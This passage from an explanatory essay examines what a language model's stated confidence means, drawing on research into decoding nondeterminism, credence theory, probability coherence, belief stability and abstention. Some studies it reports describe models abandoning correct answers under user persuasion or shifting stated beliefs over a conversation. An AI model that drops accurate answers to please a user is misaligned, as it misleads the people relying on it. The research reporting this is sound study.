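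The differences begin with rounding. A network computes each logit from a very large number of additions, and because computers store the numbers with limited precision, the order of the additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The software chooses an order of addition that suits the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had blamed graphics chips, whose parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order. The company found this explanation incomplete, because repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a chip gave results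 identical to the last digit. After it replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order for every batch size, all thousand texts were the same. The change slowed the program, and a test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a rounding difference changes the output of greedy decoding only when two tokens are nearly tied for first place. Suppose their logits differ by 0.001. At T = 1, each token has a probability of almost exactly 50%, and reversing the gap changes each probability by only 0.05 percentage points. Under greedy decoding, the same reversal takes one token from 100% to 0%. Lyon's logit is 0.69 higher than Geneva's, a gap far too large for rounding to reverse, so a model that answers immediately under greedy decoding would say Lyon every time. Long reasoning is more sensitive to rounding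 because a single near-tie can change all the text that follows.

Batching also affects the token probabilities at T = 1. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran ten questions on four small models, 50 times per configuration, while varying the other requests in the batch. Most probabilities hardly changed, but most were already close to zero. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more. This is because, under the softmax function, a small change in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)/T times as much. At T = 1, a logit error of 0.02 would change Lyon's 60% by about half a percentage point, but a probability of 99% by only 0.02 points.

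Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens' probabilities at a given step, but numerical noise can, as Fu and colleagues point out. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the randomness of the draw, which a seed controls, from variation in the computation itself, which takes changes to the server's software to control.

Users can't assume that a commercial model is deterministic at temperature 0, because its answers can still vary considerably. *A minimal probe of task modeling* tested ten models on counting repeated letters and measured the length at which each began to fail, five times per model. Nine had no temperature control, and the tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at temperature 0. If that setting had made it repeatable, its five results at a given length should always have agreed. They agreed at 83% of lengths, slightly less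 than the 87% expected from independent draws. Its five estimates of the failure point ranged from 370 to 424 letters, the widest spread of the ten models. This evidence comes from only one model on one task.

At temperature 0, specifying the exact batch determines the text, so every answer has a frequency of 0% or 100%. If the batch is left unspecified, "Queens, New York" had a frequency of 99.2% in the Feynman experiment. Leaving out the batch is like leaving out the seed, since neither is related to the question about Feynman. But a good random number generator ensures the right proportions of answers across seeds, and nothing comparable governs server traffic, so the 99.2% could be different when the server is less busy. Near a tie, the answer frequency can therefore be less well defined at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, where known probabilities determine it almost completely.

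### Whether a model can tell its own settings

A model would need some information about its decoding settings to report its answer frequency accurately. The program applies temperature and truncation after the network has computed its logits, so the computation for the first token doesn't depend on these settings. If the model must give its figure immediately, it has no information about the temperature unless the input states it.

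The tokens that the program draws become part of the model's input and provide evidence about the temperature. Suppose T is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 in the Lyon case. If the model has written "Lyon", the probability that T is 0.5 rises from 50% to 62%, because Lyon has a 78% chance at the lower temperature and a 47% chance at the higher one. If it has written "Turin", the probability falls to 10%. A long text contains many tokens that provide such evidence.

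In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) tried to get a model to infer its sampling temperature from its own text. When they asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature directly, it usually answered that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants, consider whether the sentence suggested a high or low temperature, and finish with "HIGH" or "LOW". At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

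Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal kind of introspection. They define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Here the temperature influenced the sentence, which influenced the answer. But they chose their examples to illustrate a concept and did not measure how often the model was right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, ran a controlled version. They suspected that the models were judging how creative the sentence was, regardless of what had made it creative. So they asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or a sentence of no specified kind, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from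 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 runs per model.

The answer depended mostly on the wording of the request. All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after writing a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. The subject mattered less, though three of the models answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

In a second study, Song and colleagues kept the sentences generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They showed each sentence, along with a description of the request, to all four models and asked whether the temperature had been high or low. Accuracy was no better than chance, both for these judgements and for the models' reports about sentences they had just written. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. Song and colleagues conclude that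 the successful reports came from general knowledge of what high-temperature text looks like, which any reader could apply. They reserve "introspection" for cases where a model can report on itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation.

The negative result is more informative than the Gemini examples because the experiment varied the sentence's style and the temperature separately. However, the models tested were from mid-2025 and each judged a single short sentence, so a newer model with pages of its own text might do better. A company could also write the temperature into the model's hidden instructions, but the model would still have to infer the effect of that setting on how often it answers Lyon.

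Without such help, a self-report can't follow the frequency as the temperature changes. Suppose the model writes "Lyon" and then its probability as a single token, most likely "70". Changing the temperature doesn't change which token is most likely, so 70% remains the most common report at every temperature. But the frequency of Lyon among the three cities ranges from 33% to 100% depending on the temperature, so the most common report matches it only near T = 0.68.

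### Which readings depend on the settings

How often a model gives a particular answer depends on the temperature, the truncation and, where both apply, their order. Near a tie at temperature 0, it can also depend on the server's traffic. The question of how often a model would say "Lyon" therefore has no single correct answer unless these conditions are specified.

Interpreting the rate at which a model keeps its answer requires the same information. The Lyon model keeps its answer in 90% of runs when it could abstain. If those runs are at T = 1 and the model makes the choice with a single token, the rate becomes 99% at T = 0.5 and 75% at T = 2. Keeping the answer is more likely than abstaining at all these temperatures, so one can say which option the model favors without specifying T. If the model reasons before choosing, changing T can also change which option it favors, as it did for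 answers A and B.

If the model has a credence that Lyon is the right birthplace, that credence, unlike the frequency, has a value for a given text even when T isn't specified. Whether the engraver was born in Lyon doesn't depend on the temperature. Neither does the network's internal computation for a given text, apart from rounding, so changing T from 1 to 0.5 halfway through a conversation doesn't alter how the network processes the existing text. Settings can influence which reasoning the model writes, and so perhaps what it comes to believe in a particular run. They also make the credence harder to measure, because both repeated answers and stated percentages are produced by sampling.

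A forecaster can also have a credence about the model's next answer without knowing the decoding settings. If they think the temperature is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, they can average the answer's frequencies at those temperatures, 78% and 47%, to get 63%. This forecast can be scored against the next answer, though the forecaster has no single frequency to compare it with.

Calibration depends on the decoding settings even when the credence does not. At T = 1, the Lyon model is right on half of the questions for which it reports 70%. At another temperature, it would give different answers and report 70% for a different group of them, and the share that were correct could differ. A developer who tests a model's calibration with greedy decoding but releases the model at T = 1 has not measured the calibration that users will get.

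## The probability as a degree of belief

A person who says "I'm 70% sure" is usually reporting a credence, or degree of belief, in a proposition such as "The engraver was born in Lyon". Credences range from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If the Lyon model's 70% is also a report of a credence, the model must have one, and philosophers disagree about what having a credence involves.

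### Beliefs as causes and beliefs as betting odds

On the mentalist account, a credence is a real state of mind that helps cause behaviour. For example, someone carries an umbrella because they want to stay dry and are fairly confident that it will rain. On the behaviourist account, a credence is a number that an observer derives from a person's choices, whatever the person's state of mind.

The behaviourist account draws heavily on the philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1920s proposal to measure belief by betting. Suppose a ticket pays €100 if the engraver was born in Lyon and nothing otherwise. Someone who would pay at most €50 for it has a credence of 50% that the engraver was born there. This assumes that every euro is worth the same to them, which isn't true of most people.

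In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage removed that assumption with a theorem that starts from preferences alone. If a person's preferences obey certain axioms, the person chooses as if they were maximising expected utility with a set of credences. One axiom, for example, is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. As Keeling and Street explain, the theorem determines the credences uniquely and the utilities up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

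Suppose the Lyon model reports 70% but buys the ticket only at prices below €50. A behaviourist who accepts the assumption about money would say that its credence is 50% and the report is wrong. A mentalist would treat the purchases as evidence about an internal state, and might decide that the state corresponds to 70% and that something else, such as training that discourages gambling, keeps the bids low. The accounts also disagree about a program that looks up every choice in an enormous table. It could bet as consistently as Savage requires without any state that represents how likely Lyon is.

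### Believing an answer and expecting to give it

A student who always ticks B when stuck can be 95% sure of ticking B on the next question but only 25% sure that B is right. A language model could likewise have one credence that Lyon is the true birthplace (its correctness credence) and another that it will answer Lyon (its self-prediction credence). Under greedy decoding, a well-informed model could have a correctness credence of 50% and a self-prediction credence of 100%.

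The Principal Principle, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1980, connects credences to chances. If someone knows that an event A has chance x, their credence in A should normally be x as well:

cr(A | ch(A) = x and E) = x.

Here cr is the person's credence, ch is the objective chance, and E is their other evidence. The principle holds only if E is admissible, meaning that it bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. The results of earlier coin tosses are admissible evidence about the next toss, but a glimpse of the coin after it has landed is not.

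For a language model, the relevant chance is the answer frequency. Given the information that a new run has a 60% chance of naming Lyon, the Lyon model should have a self-prediction credence of 60% for that run. The random seed would be inadmissible evidence because it determines the answer. The chance can rise or fall during a run as the model writes its reasoning.

A model that doesn't know its chances should average over the possibilities, like the forecaster who didn't know the temperature:

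cr(A) = Σ x · cr(ch(A) = x).

If the Lyon model considers a chance of 50% and a chance of 90% equally likely, its self-prediction credence should be 70%. Its report of 70% would then honestly express a reasonable credence, even though the frequency is 60%. The 10 points would measure how little the model knows about itself. (Whether anyone can sensibly have credences about an act they are still deciding on is a further problem.)

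The Principal Principle doesn't give the model a credence that its answer is correct, because the 60% is the chance that it will say Lyon. To get from that chance to a credence about the birthplace, the model would need evidence about how often its common answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues found a link between how often some pretrained models give an answer and how often that answer is right, but this finding is about those models' records, and other models may lack the link.

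### Whether language models have credences

Researchers often write that a model "is confident" in an answer, and Keeling and Street argue that most of them mean it literally. They consider whether "confidence" is short for a token probability. That would work for a claim like "the next word is 'mat'", but researchers also describe models as confident in claims about films and history. If researchers only wanted a useful number, whether or not it reflected a belief, calibration would be enough. But many say they want honest models, and Lin and colleagues warned that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model could have a confidence of its own, which the imitation might misrepresent.

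Keeling and Street add that researchers must have the mentalist account in mind, since they rarely cite consistent choices as evidence and often say that confidence gives insight into how a model works. This is a convincing reading of what researchers mean, but it doesn't show that the states they describe exist.

The paper concludes that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. It sets aside models' statements about themselves, because training teaches them to imitate people who report beliefs. A better argument would show that credences are the best explanation of something models can do. For instance, a model can move through a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout. Credences about the layout would explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language.

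There is also evidence from inside the networks. Researchers have trained small networks, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using only a language model's internal activations. The probes do better than chance, so the activations carry information about truth. But Keeling and Street point out that a probe would also succeed if the model had *desires* whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

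Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise another difficulty. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining, falsely, that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. In a network with only pretraining, the function of the states is to help predict text, whether or not the text is true, so by this standard they aren't beliefs. Training that rewards truthful answers could change the states' function and turn them into beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that this proposal has a weakness, because human raters reward what they *think* is true.

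### Three bridges from tokens to beliefs

Even if models have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that current methods can measure them. Their objection to inferring beliefs from the spread of sampled answers led to the proposal to sample at temperature 1. They also look for a bridge principle, a rule for converting token probabilities into a credence in a proposition, and reject each candidate.

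If asked "Was the engraver born in Lyon?", the network might give 40% to "Yes", 10% to other ways of saying yes, such as "sure", 25% to "No" and its equivalents, 15% to "probably", and 10% to irrelevant words.

| Bridge principle | Calculation | Credence in Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: the probability of "Yes" | 40% | 40% |
| Additive: the probability of all affirmations | 40% + 10% | 50% |
| Normalised: affirmations as a share of affirmations and denials | 50% / (50% + 25%) | 67% |

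The simple principle fails because it leaves out "sure", which affirms the claim just as "Yes" does. The additive principle includes "sure", but it gives a credence of 50% that the engraver was born in Lyon and 25% that the engraver wasn't, and these should add up to 100%. The model assigns the other 25% to "probably" and the irrelevant words.

The normalised principle removes the gap by ignoring everything except affirmations and denials. Ignoring "triangle" or "Basingstoke" is justifiable because those words express no attitude to the claim, but the principle also ignores "probably", which does express one. Including "probably" brings back the problem of how to count hedged answers. The choice of wording for the question also remains arbitrary.

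Hofweber and colleagues nevertheless define a model's credence by essentially the normalised principle, extended to longer replies such as "I couldn't agree more". They deliberately exclude hedged replies such as "I'm quite sure that it was Lyon", which contain both an answer and a comment on the speaker's own confidence. That comment ought to match the credence. If hedges helped to determine the credence, nobody could use it to check whether the hedges were appropriate.

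This is a good answer to the charge that the principle excludes "probably" arbitrarily. But the definition assumes that a model says "Yes" more often the more strongly it believes something, and training can break that link. Suppose a model has a credence of 55% in Lyon, and developers have rewarded it for correct yes-or-no answers. Its best policy is to say "Yes" every time, so the formula gives a credence of 100%. Hofweber and colleagues think training for truthfulness is what allows a model to have beliefs, but if that training rewards correct answers, it also makes their measure of those beliefs less reliable.

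### The biased coin

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, describe the general problem behind this example. If a model knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, three tasks involving the coin can call for three different probabilities of heads.

A model completing the sentence "The coin landed on" should write "heads" as often as people do in comparable writing. Writers may favour "heads" for reasons unrelated to coins, and language models do write it too often. Models have also described bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow.

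If the task is to predict the next toss, the model should output "heads" every time, because always giving the most likely answer is right most often, as with the three candidate answers earlier. The ideal probability of the word "heads" is therefore 100%.

If a user asks for the probability of heads, the right answer is "60%". The reply now contains the probability of heads, and a model that is sure of that figure should give this reply with a probability close to 100%. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction. They recommend it because the accurate answer is the probability itself, so a model rewarded for accuracy has no reason to shift the figure.

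On this view, some of what researchers call overconfidence is a category error, because it confuses how consistently a model gives an answer with its credence that the answer is correct. A model with 60% credence in a date of birth and no better candidate should give that date on every run. Its token probability for the date is then 100%, which correctly measures how often it will give that answer and is compatible with an accurate estimate of how uncertain the date is. The model should have a credence of 100% that it will give the date and 60% that the date is correct.

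The argument is about which number a good model *should* get right, and existing models may get it wrong. Stated probabilities came last in Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice comparison. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but reply that ordinary training can improve them, whereas fixing token probabilities would mean changing the training text or the objective.

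### One belief behind sixteen answers

If a stated probability expresses a belief, it should fit the model's other behaviour. But according to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Pal and colleagues (2025) found that well-calibrated reports don't necessarily lead to consistent actions.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a much larger test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They start from the interpretationist view that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. They therefore asked whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, could predict its other answers about the same case.

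The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. Each medical case was a profile of a real patient from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, the model read a transcript of the party game Werewolf, in which some players have a hidden role, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. The third domain used social science experiments, and the unknown was which of two conditions had the higher average result.

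For every case, Smolin and Wilder gave each of nine models 16 separate prompts at temperature 1. One asked for a numerical probability. Two asked for a likelihood on a five-step scale, in words or as a range of percentages. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these came in matched sets, which presented the same choice in different ways:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
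- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

If the probability of disease is p, the bet has a positive expected gain when 4p > 1 − p, or p > 20%. Minimising expected cost gives the same threshold. Other sets had thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

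The statistical model assigns each case a latent belief z between 0 and 1, which nobody observes directly. The stated probability varies randomly around z. For a decision, the chance P of choosing "yes" follows

ln[P/(1 − P)] = α + β · ln[z/(1 − z)],

where α and β are constants for each prompt and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The ratio of α to β determines the threshold, the value of z at which P is 50%. The size of β determines how strictly the model applies it. With a threshold of 20%, a belief of 30% leads to "yes" 63% of the time if β is 1, and 94% of the time if β is 5.

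Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from one group of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three probability questions and predicted the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, the share of case pairs ranked in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. For highly capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the results.

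In a harder test, the researchers predicted decisions in a framing or domain they had not used to estimate the constants. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate even when both were new. This is stronger evidence of a common belief, because a method that had only learned patterns in the responses to particular prompts would fail on new ones.

### How much one stated number reveals

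In the best models, the numerical probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance. Smolin and Wilder calculated this share by measuring how far the concordance index rose above 0.5 with the probability alone, then dividing that by the rise with the full set of answers. For example, if the index was 0.87 with the probability alone and 0.90 with the full set, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

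Keeling and Street objected that self-reports can't directly indicate credences, because the program samples those reports. The 90% result largely resolves this objection for strong models. Sampling adds noise, as it would to any measuring instrument, but the noise has little effect in these models.

However, the concordance index depends only on the order of the cases. If a model added 20 points to every figure between 10% and 70%, the order of those cases would stay the same and so would its score. Whether 70% means 70% depends on the thresholds at which the model's decisions switch from "no" to "yes". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that the paper plots, switched close to the probability that the instructions implied. Weaker models switched at other probabilities, which varied with the framing. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the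 equivalent medical decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's stated probability leaves out information that the model uses in its decisions. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of a disease and, in separate conversations, recommends treating half of them. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the recommendations reflect information that the stated 30% left out. The researchers found such omissions on diagnostic tasks in four medical settings, but they were small in the strongest models. The test needs no assumption about what the model values, so it avoids the problem that made the Lyon model's ticket purchases hard to interpret.

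These studies support attributing beliefs to models in the behaviourist or interpretationist sense. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Their prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a model could write down an estimate of the risk and then apply the rule it was given. The belief that guided the decision would then be partly in the generated text.

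The 16 prompts also concern kidneys, werewolves and experiments, not what the model will say next. The results therefore support reading a strong model's 70% for Lyon as its degree of belief that Lyon is correct. A model could have very consistent beliefs about kidney disease without knowing how often it would recommend a test.

### Beliefs that form during reasoning

A model's weights are the same in every conversation, but its reasoning varies, so it may not have one fixed belief about a case. To test this, Smolin and Wilder asked two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about 30 cases in each domain without committing to a number. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case and then five probabilities after each one, for a total of 750 answers per model and domain.

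Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. Typically, about half of the variation within a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. In a further experiment with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, the model's answers after one piece usually predicted its other answers after that piece better than they predicted its answers after a different piece, though they had some predictive value there too.

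Runs of the same network therefore share many beliefs, but each run can also form its own. In the Lyon case, one line of reasoning might lead to a credence of 80% and another to 40%. A report of 80% after the first would accurately state that run's credence, but it would be a poor guide to what the model would believe if the user asked again.

### Incoherent probabilities

The main argument against attributing credences to language models is that their probabilities often contradict one another. Suppose a model, asked about someone's birthplace in separate conversations, gives 70% for Lyon, 35% for Geneva and 10% for Turin. A bookmaker could sell it a ticket on each city that pays €100 if the person was born there. At prices matching the model's probabilities, the three tickets cost €115 in total, but at most one can pay out, so the model would lose at least €15. Philosophers call a set of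 bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. A bookmaker can construct one against someone exactly when their credences break the rules of probability.

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models' predictions about the world are guaranteed to be incoherent, because their outputs reflect the probabilities of words. This would rule out perfect rationality, which no human achieves either. The argument leaves open how large the inconsistencies are, and a model whose probabilities add up to 101% is only very mildly vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

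The inconsistencies were substantial in early models. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's judgements do. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

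Zhu and Griffiths also explain how the models could have coherent beliefs but report incoherent probabilities. In a theory developed for human judgement, the mind draws a few samples from a coherent underlying probability θ and, because a few samples are unreliable, adjusts the estimate towards 50%. With eight samples and a moderate adjustment, the average report would be 0.8θ + 0.1. If the underlying probabilities of the three events above are 50%, 30% and 80%, the average reports are 50%, 34% and 74%. The underlying values give a sum of zero, but the reports give 10 points, entirely because of the adjustment. The data fit this theory but don't prove it, since a rival theory based on random noise fits them about as well.

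Incoherence can also be a defect in beliefs that a model really has. Hofweber and colleagues compare a toaster, to which the rules of rationality don't apply, with a person who breaks those rules by having contradictory beliefs. They use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce to show why a model that aims at truth should be coherent. Suppose its credences are 70% that the engraver was born in Lyon and 50% that the engraver wasn't. The sum of the squared errors, as in the Brier score, is 0.34 if the engraver was born in Lyon and 0.74 if not. Credences of 60% and 40% would reduce these totals to 0.32 and 0.72. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower error in every possible case.

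Newer models do much better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them on the law of total probability. Suppose a news source has a 70% chance of being careful, and its report has a 90% chance of being true if it is careful and a 50% chance if it is careless. The probability that the report is true should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one calculated from its other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

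Potash also separated noise from real inconsistency by asking some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's often stayed on the same side of zero, which suggests that the judgements themselves conflicted. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had persistent gaps of similar size, equivalent to about 7 to 9 points for probabilities near 50%. In every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers, so users can treat an inconsistency as a sign that an answer is unreliable, even when nobody knows the truth.

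Coherence may depend on whether the model can see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of real events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, they found violations in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B failed in one of 30 scenarios. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations.

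However, the improvement within a conversation is weak evidence of a coherent belief, because a model that has just written 70% for Lyon can get 30% for "not Lyon" by subtraction. Potash's results are stronger evidence, since each question came in a new conversation. But every prompt there supplied the relevant records, and on questions that stated all the probabilities, coherence required only correct arithmetic. A question about an obscure engraver comes without such records, so the model has to rely on what its weights retain from training, as it did in the forecasting questions. In those cases, a figure of 70% in one conversation may be inconsistent with the figures it would give in another.

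## The probability as a disposition to stand by the answer

When the Lyon model is allowed to abstain, it keeps Lyon as its answer in 90% of runs. A user might take its reported 70% as a sign of such a tendency, since people who are sure of an answer are usually harder to talk out of it and more willing to act on it. The 70% would then indicate a disposition, which is a tendency to do something under certain conditions.

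### Triggers and manifestations

A disposition has a trigger and a manifestation. For fragility, the trigger is a knock and the manifestation is breaking. A glass can be fragile even if it is never knocked and never breaks. In the same way, a model can have a tendency to keep the answer "Lyon" when given the option to abstain, even if its chat program never offers that option, because its weights already determine how it would respond.

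Even when the trigger occurs, something else may prevent the disposition from showing. A hidden instruction to answer every question would make a model keep the answer "Lyon" even if it would otherwise abstain. The trigger can also change the disposition it is meant to reveal. If a researcher offers the chance to abstain and also warns that some questions are faulty, the model may abstain because of the warning.

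Unlike a count of actual runs, a disposition doesn't depend on anyone having offered the choice. On the propensity account, the 60% chance of saying Lyon is also a disposition, triggered by the question. A disposition to stand by Lyon can be triggered only after the model has answered.

Dispositions can vary in strength in two ways. One glass may break more often than another when dropped from the same height, or it may break from a lower height. For a model, one can measure how often it keeps its answer after a single objection, or how many objections it takes to change the answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answered that elves in *The Lord of the Rings* are immortal, then gave up that answer at the third turn of a persuasive conversation. A figure like 70% fits a rate better than a number of objections, but the rate is undefined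 until someone specifies which objection the model faces.

### Ways to stand by Lyon

Suppose the Lyon model responds to five triggers as follows:

| What happens after the model says Lyon | What the model does |
|---|---|
| The user repeats the question | Says Lyon again in 97% of runs |
| The user says "I think that's wrong" | Keeps Lyon in 75% of runs |
| The user says "It was Geneva" | Keeps Lyon in 20% of runs |
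| Someone offers a ticket that pays €100 if Lyon is right | Buys it only at prices below €50 |
| The program allows it to abstain | Keeps Lyon in 90% of runs |

None of these figures is 70%, and they don't contradict one another, because they come from different tests. A model may repeat an answer just because the word is already in the conversation, and repeating it carries no risk, whereas a bet can lose money. An objection gives the model new information, and one that names Geneva also gives it another answer to adopt.

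Such tendencies come apart in real models too. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, took 81 wrong answers to trivia questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had kept when asked to answer again. Asking the same questions in a fresh chat corrected none of them. Yet when Tran gave the model the option to abstain, it withheld 94% of these answers. It was very likely to repeat them and very unlikely to commit to them. (It also withheld 62% of the correct answers that it had repeated, so the option made it cautious in general.)

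### Answers under pushback

Tran also separated a user's reaction, such as objecting or agreeing, from any answer the user supplies. Supplying an answer made the models change theirs, whether the new one was right or wrong. When Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B the right answers to the 81 questions, the model corrected 75% to 95% of its errors, depending on the wording. Objecting without offering an alternative made answers unstable but rarely corrected a wrong one. Keeping an answer under pushback therefore involves several dispositions, and a model can have one without the others.

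The model's stated confidence did not follow any of them closely. It fell as the conversation went on, even when the user only repeated the question and accuracy stayed the same.

A model that gives way has not necessarily shown that its earlier confidence was insincere. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that even "Are you sure?" can be evidence of a mistake, because a user who agreed would be unlikely to ask. Suppose a model has a credence of 70% in Lyon, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, its credence should be

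(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14/0.32 = 44%.

The model could reasonably withdraw Lyon at this point, and its earlier 70% would still have been an accurate report of what it believed.

How much a credence should move depends on the evidence behind it. Someone who has seen 700 heads in 1,000 tosses of a bent coin might estimate the chance of heads at 70%, and so might someone who has seen 7 heads in 10. If the next ten tosses all land tails, the overall share of heads drops to 69% for the first person and 35% for the second. Both started with the same estimate, but the first person's was much more stable.

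Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turn this difference into a measurement. They use probes to estimate, from a model's internal activations, how probable it takes a statement P to be. They then estimate the probability of P given each other statement x that the model does not reject. The stability of P is the share of these statements for which

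Pr(P | x) > t,

where t is the lowest probability among the statements that the probe classes as believed. If P stays above t for 150 of 200 other statements, its stability is 0.75. In their example, a model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile.

The researchers paired statements that had similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged each model three times on every statement. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject area, the probability of the model's first response changed more, on average, for the less stable statements. The effect was small, with a median difference of 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge. Only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero, and one was entirely below it. This is modest evidence that the measure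 predicts behaviour. The coin example alone shows that one percentage can't convey both how strong a belief is and how well it would survive a challenge.

A model's tendency to keep its answer can also change during a conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. A forecast of whether a model will keep its answer may therefore become inaccurate as the conversation continues.

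One could instead ask a model directly how often it would give way. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) used such questions, including how often a model would drop a correct answer when a user disagreed. Between 72% and 75% of the models' answers about themselves were exactly 0, compared with about half of their answers about AI assistants in general. An answer of 0 looks more like a statement of policy than a forecast of the model's behavior.

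### How confidence affects abstention

The disposition that researchers have connected most closely with confidence is committing to an answer when the model could abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence influences this choice. Four models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions. The researchers measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen option, after dividing the logits by a temperature that made these probabilities match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

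In the first round, GPT-4o had to answer every question and was right on 63.7% of them. When it could abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and was right on 69.1% of the rest. Its calibrated token probabilities from the first round predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty. At a confidence of 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

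To test for a causal effect, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a network's activations while it processes text. The pattern was the difference between Gemma 3 27B's average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Without steering, the abstention rate was 28.2%. Adding the pattern cut the rate to 7.0% at the strongest setting, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

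This effect is large, but it is harder to interpret because of how the researchers built the pattern. They ranked questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in the option to abstain. The pattern therefore reflects both how sure the model was of its answer and how strongly it leaned towards abstaining, so adding it would likely change how often the model abstained.

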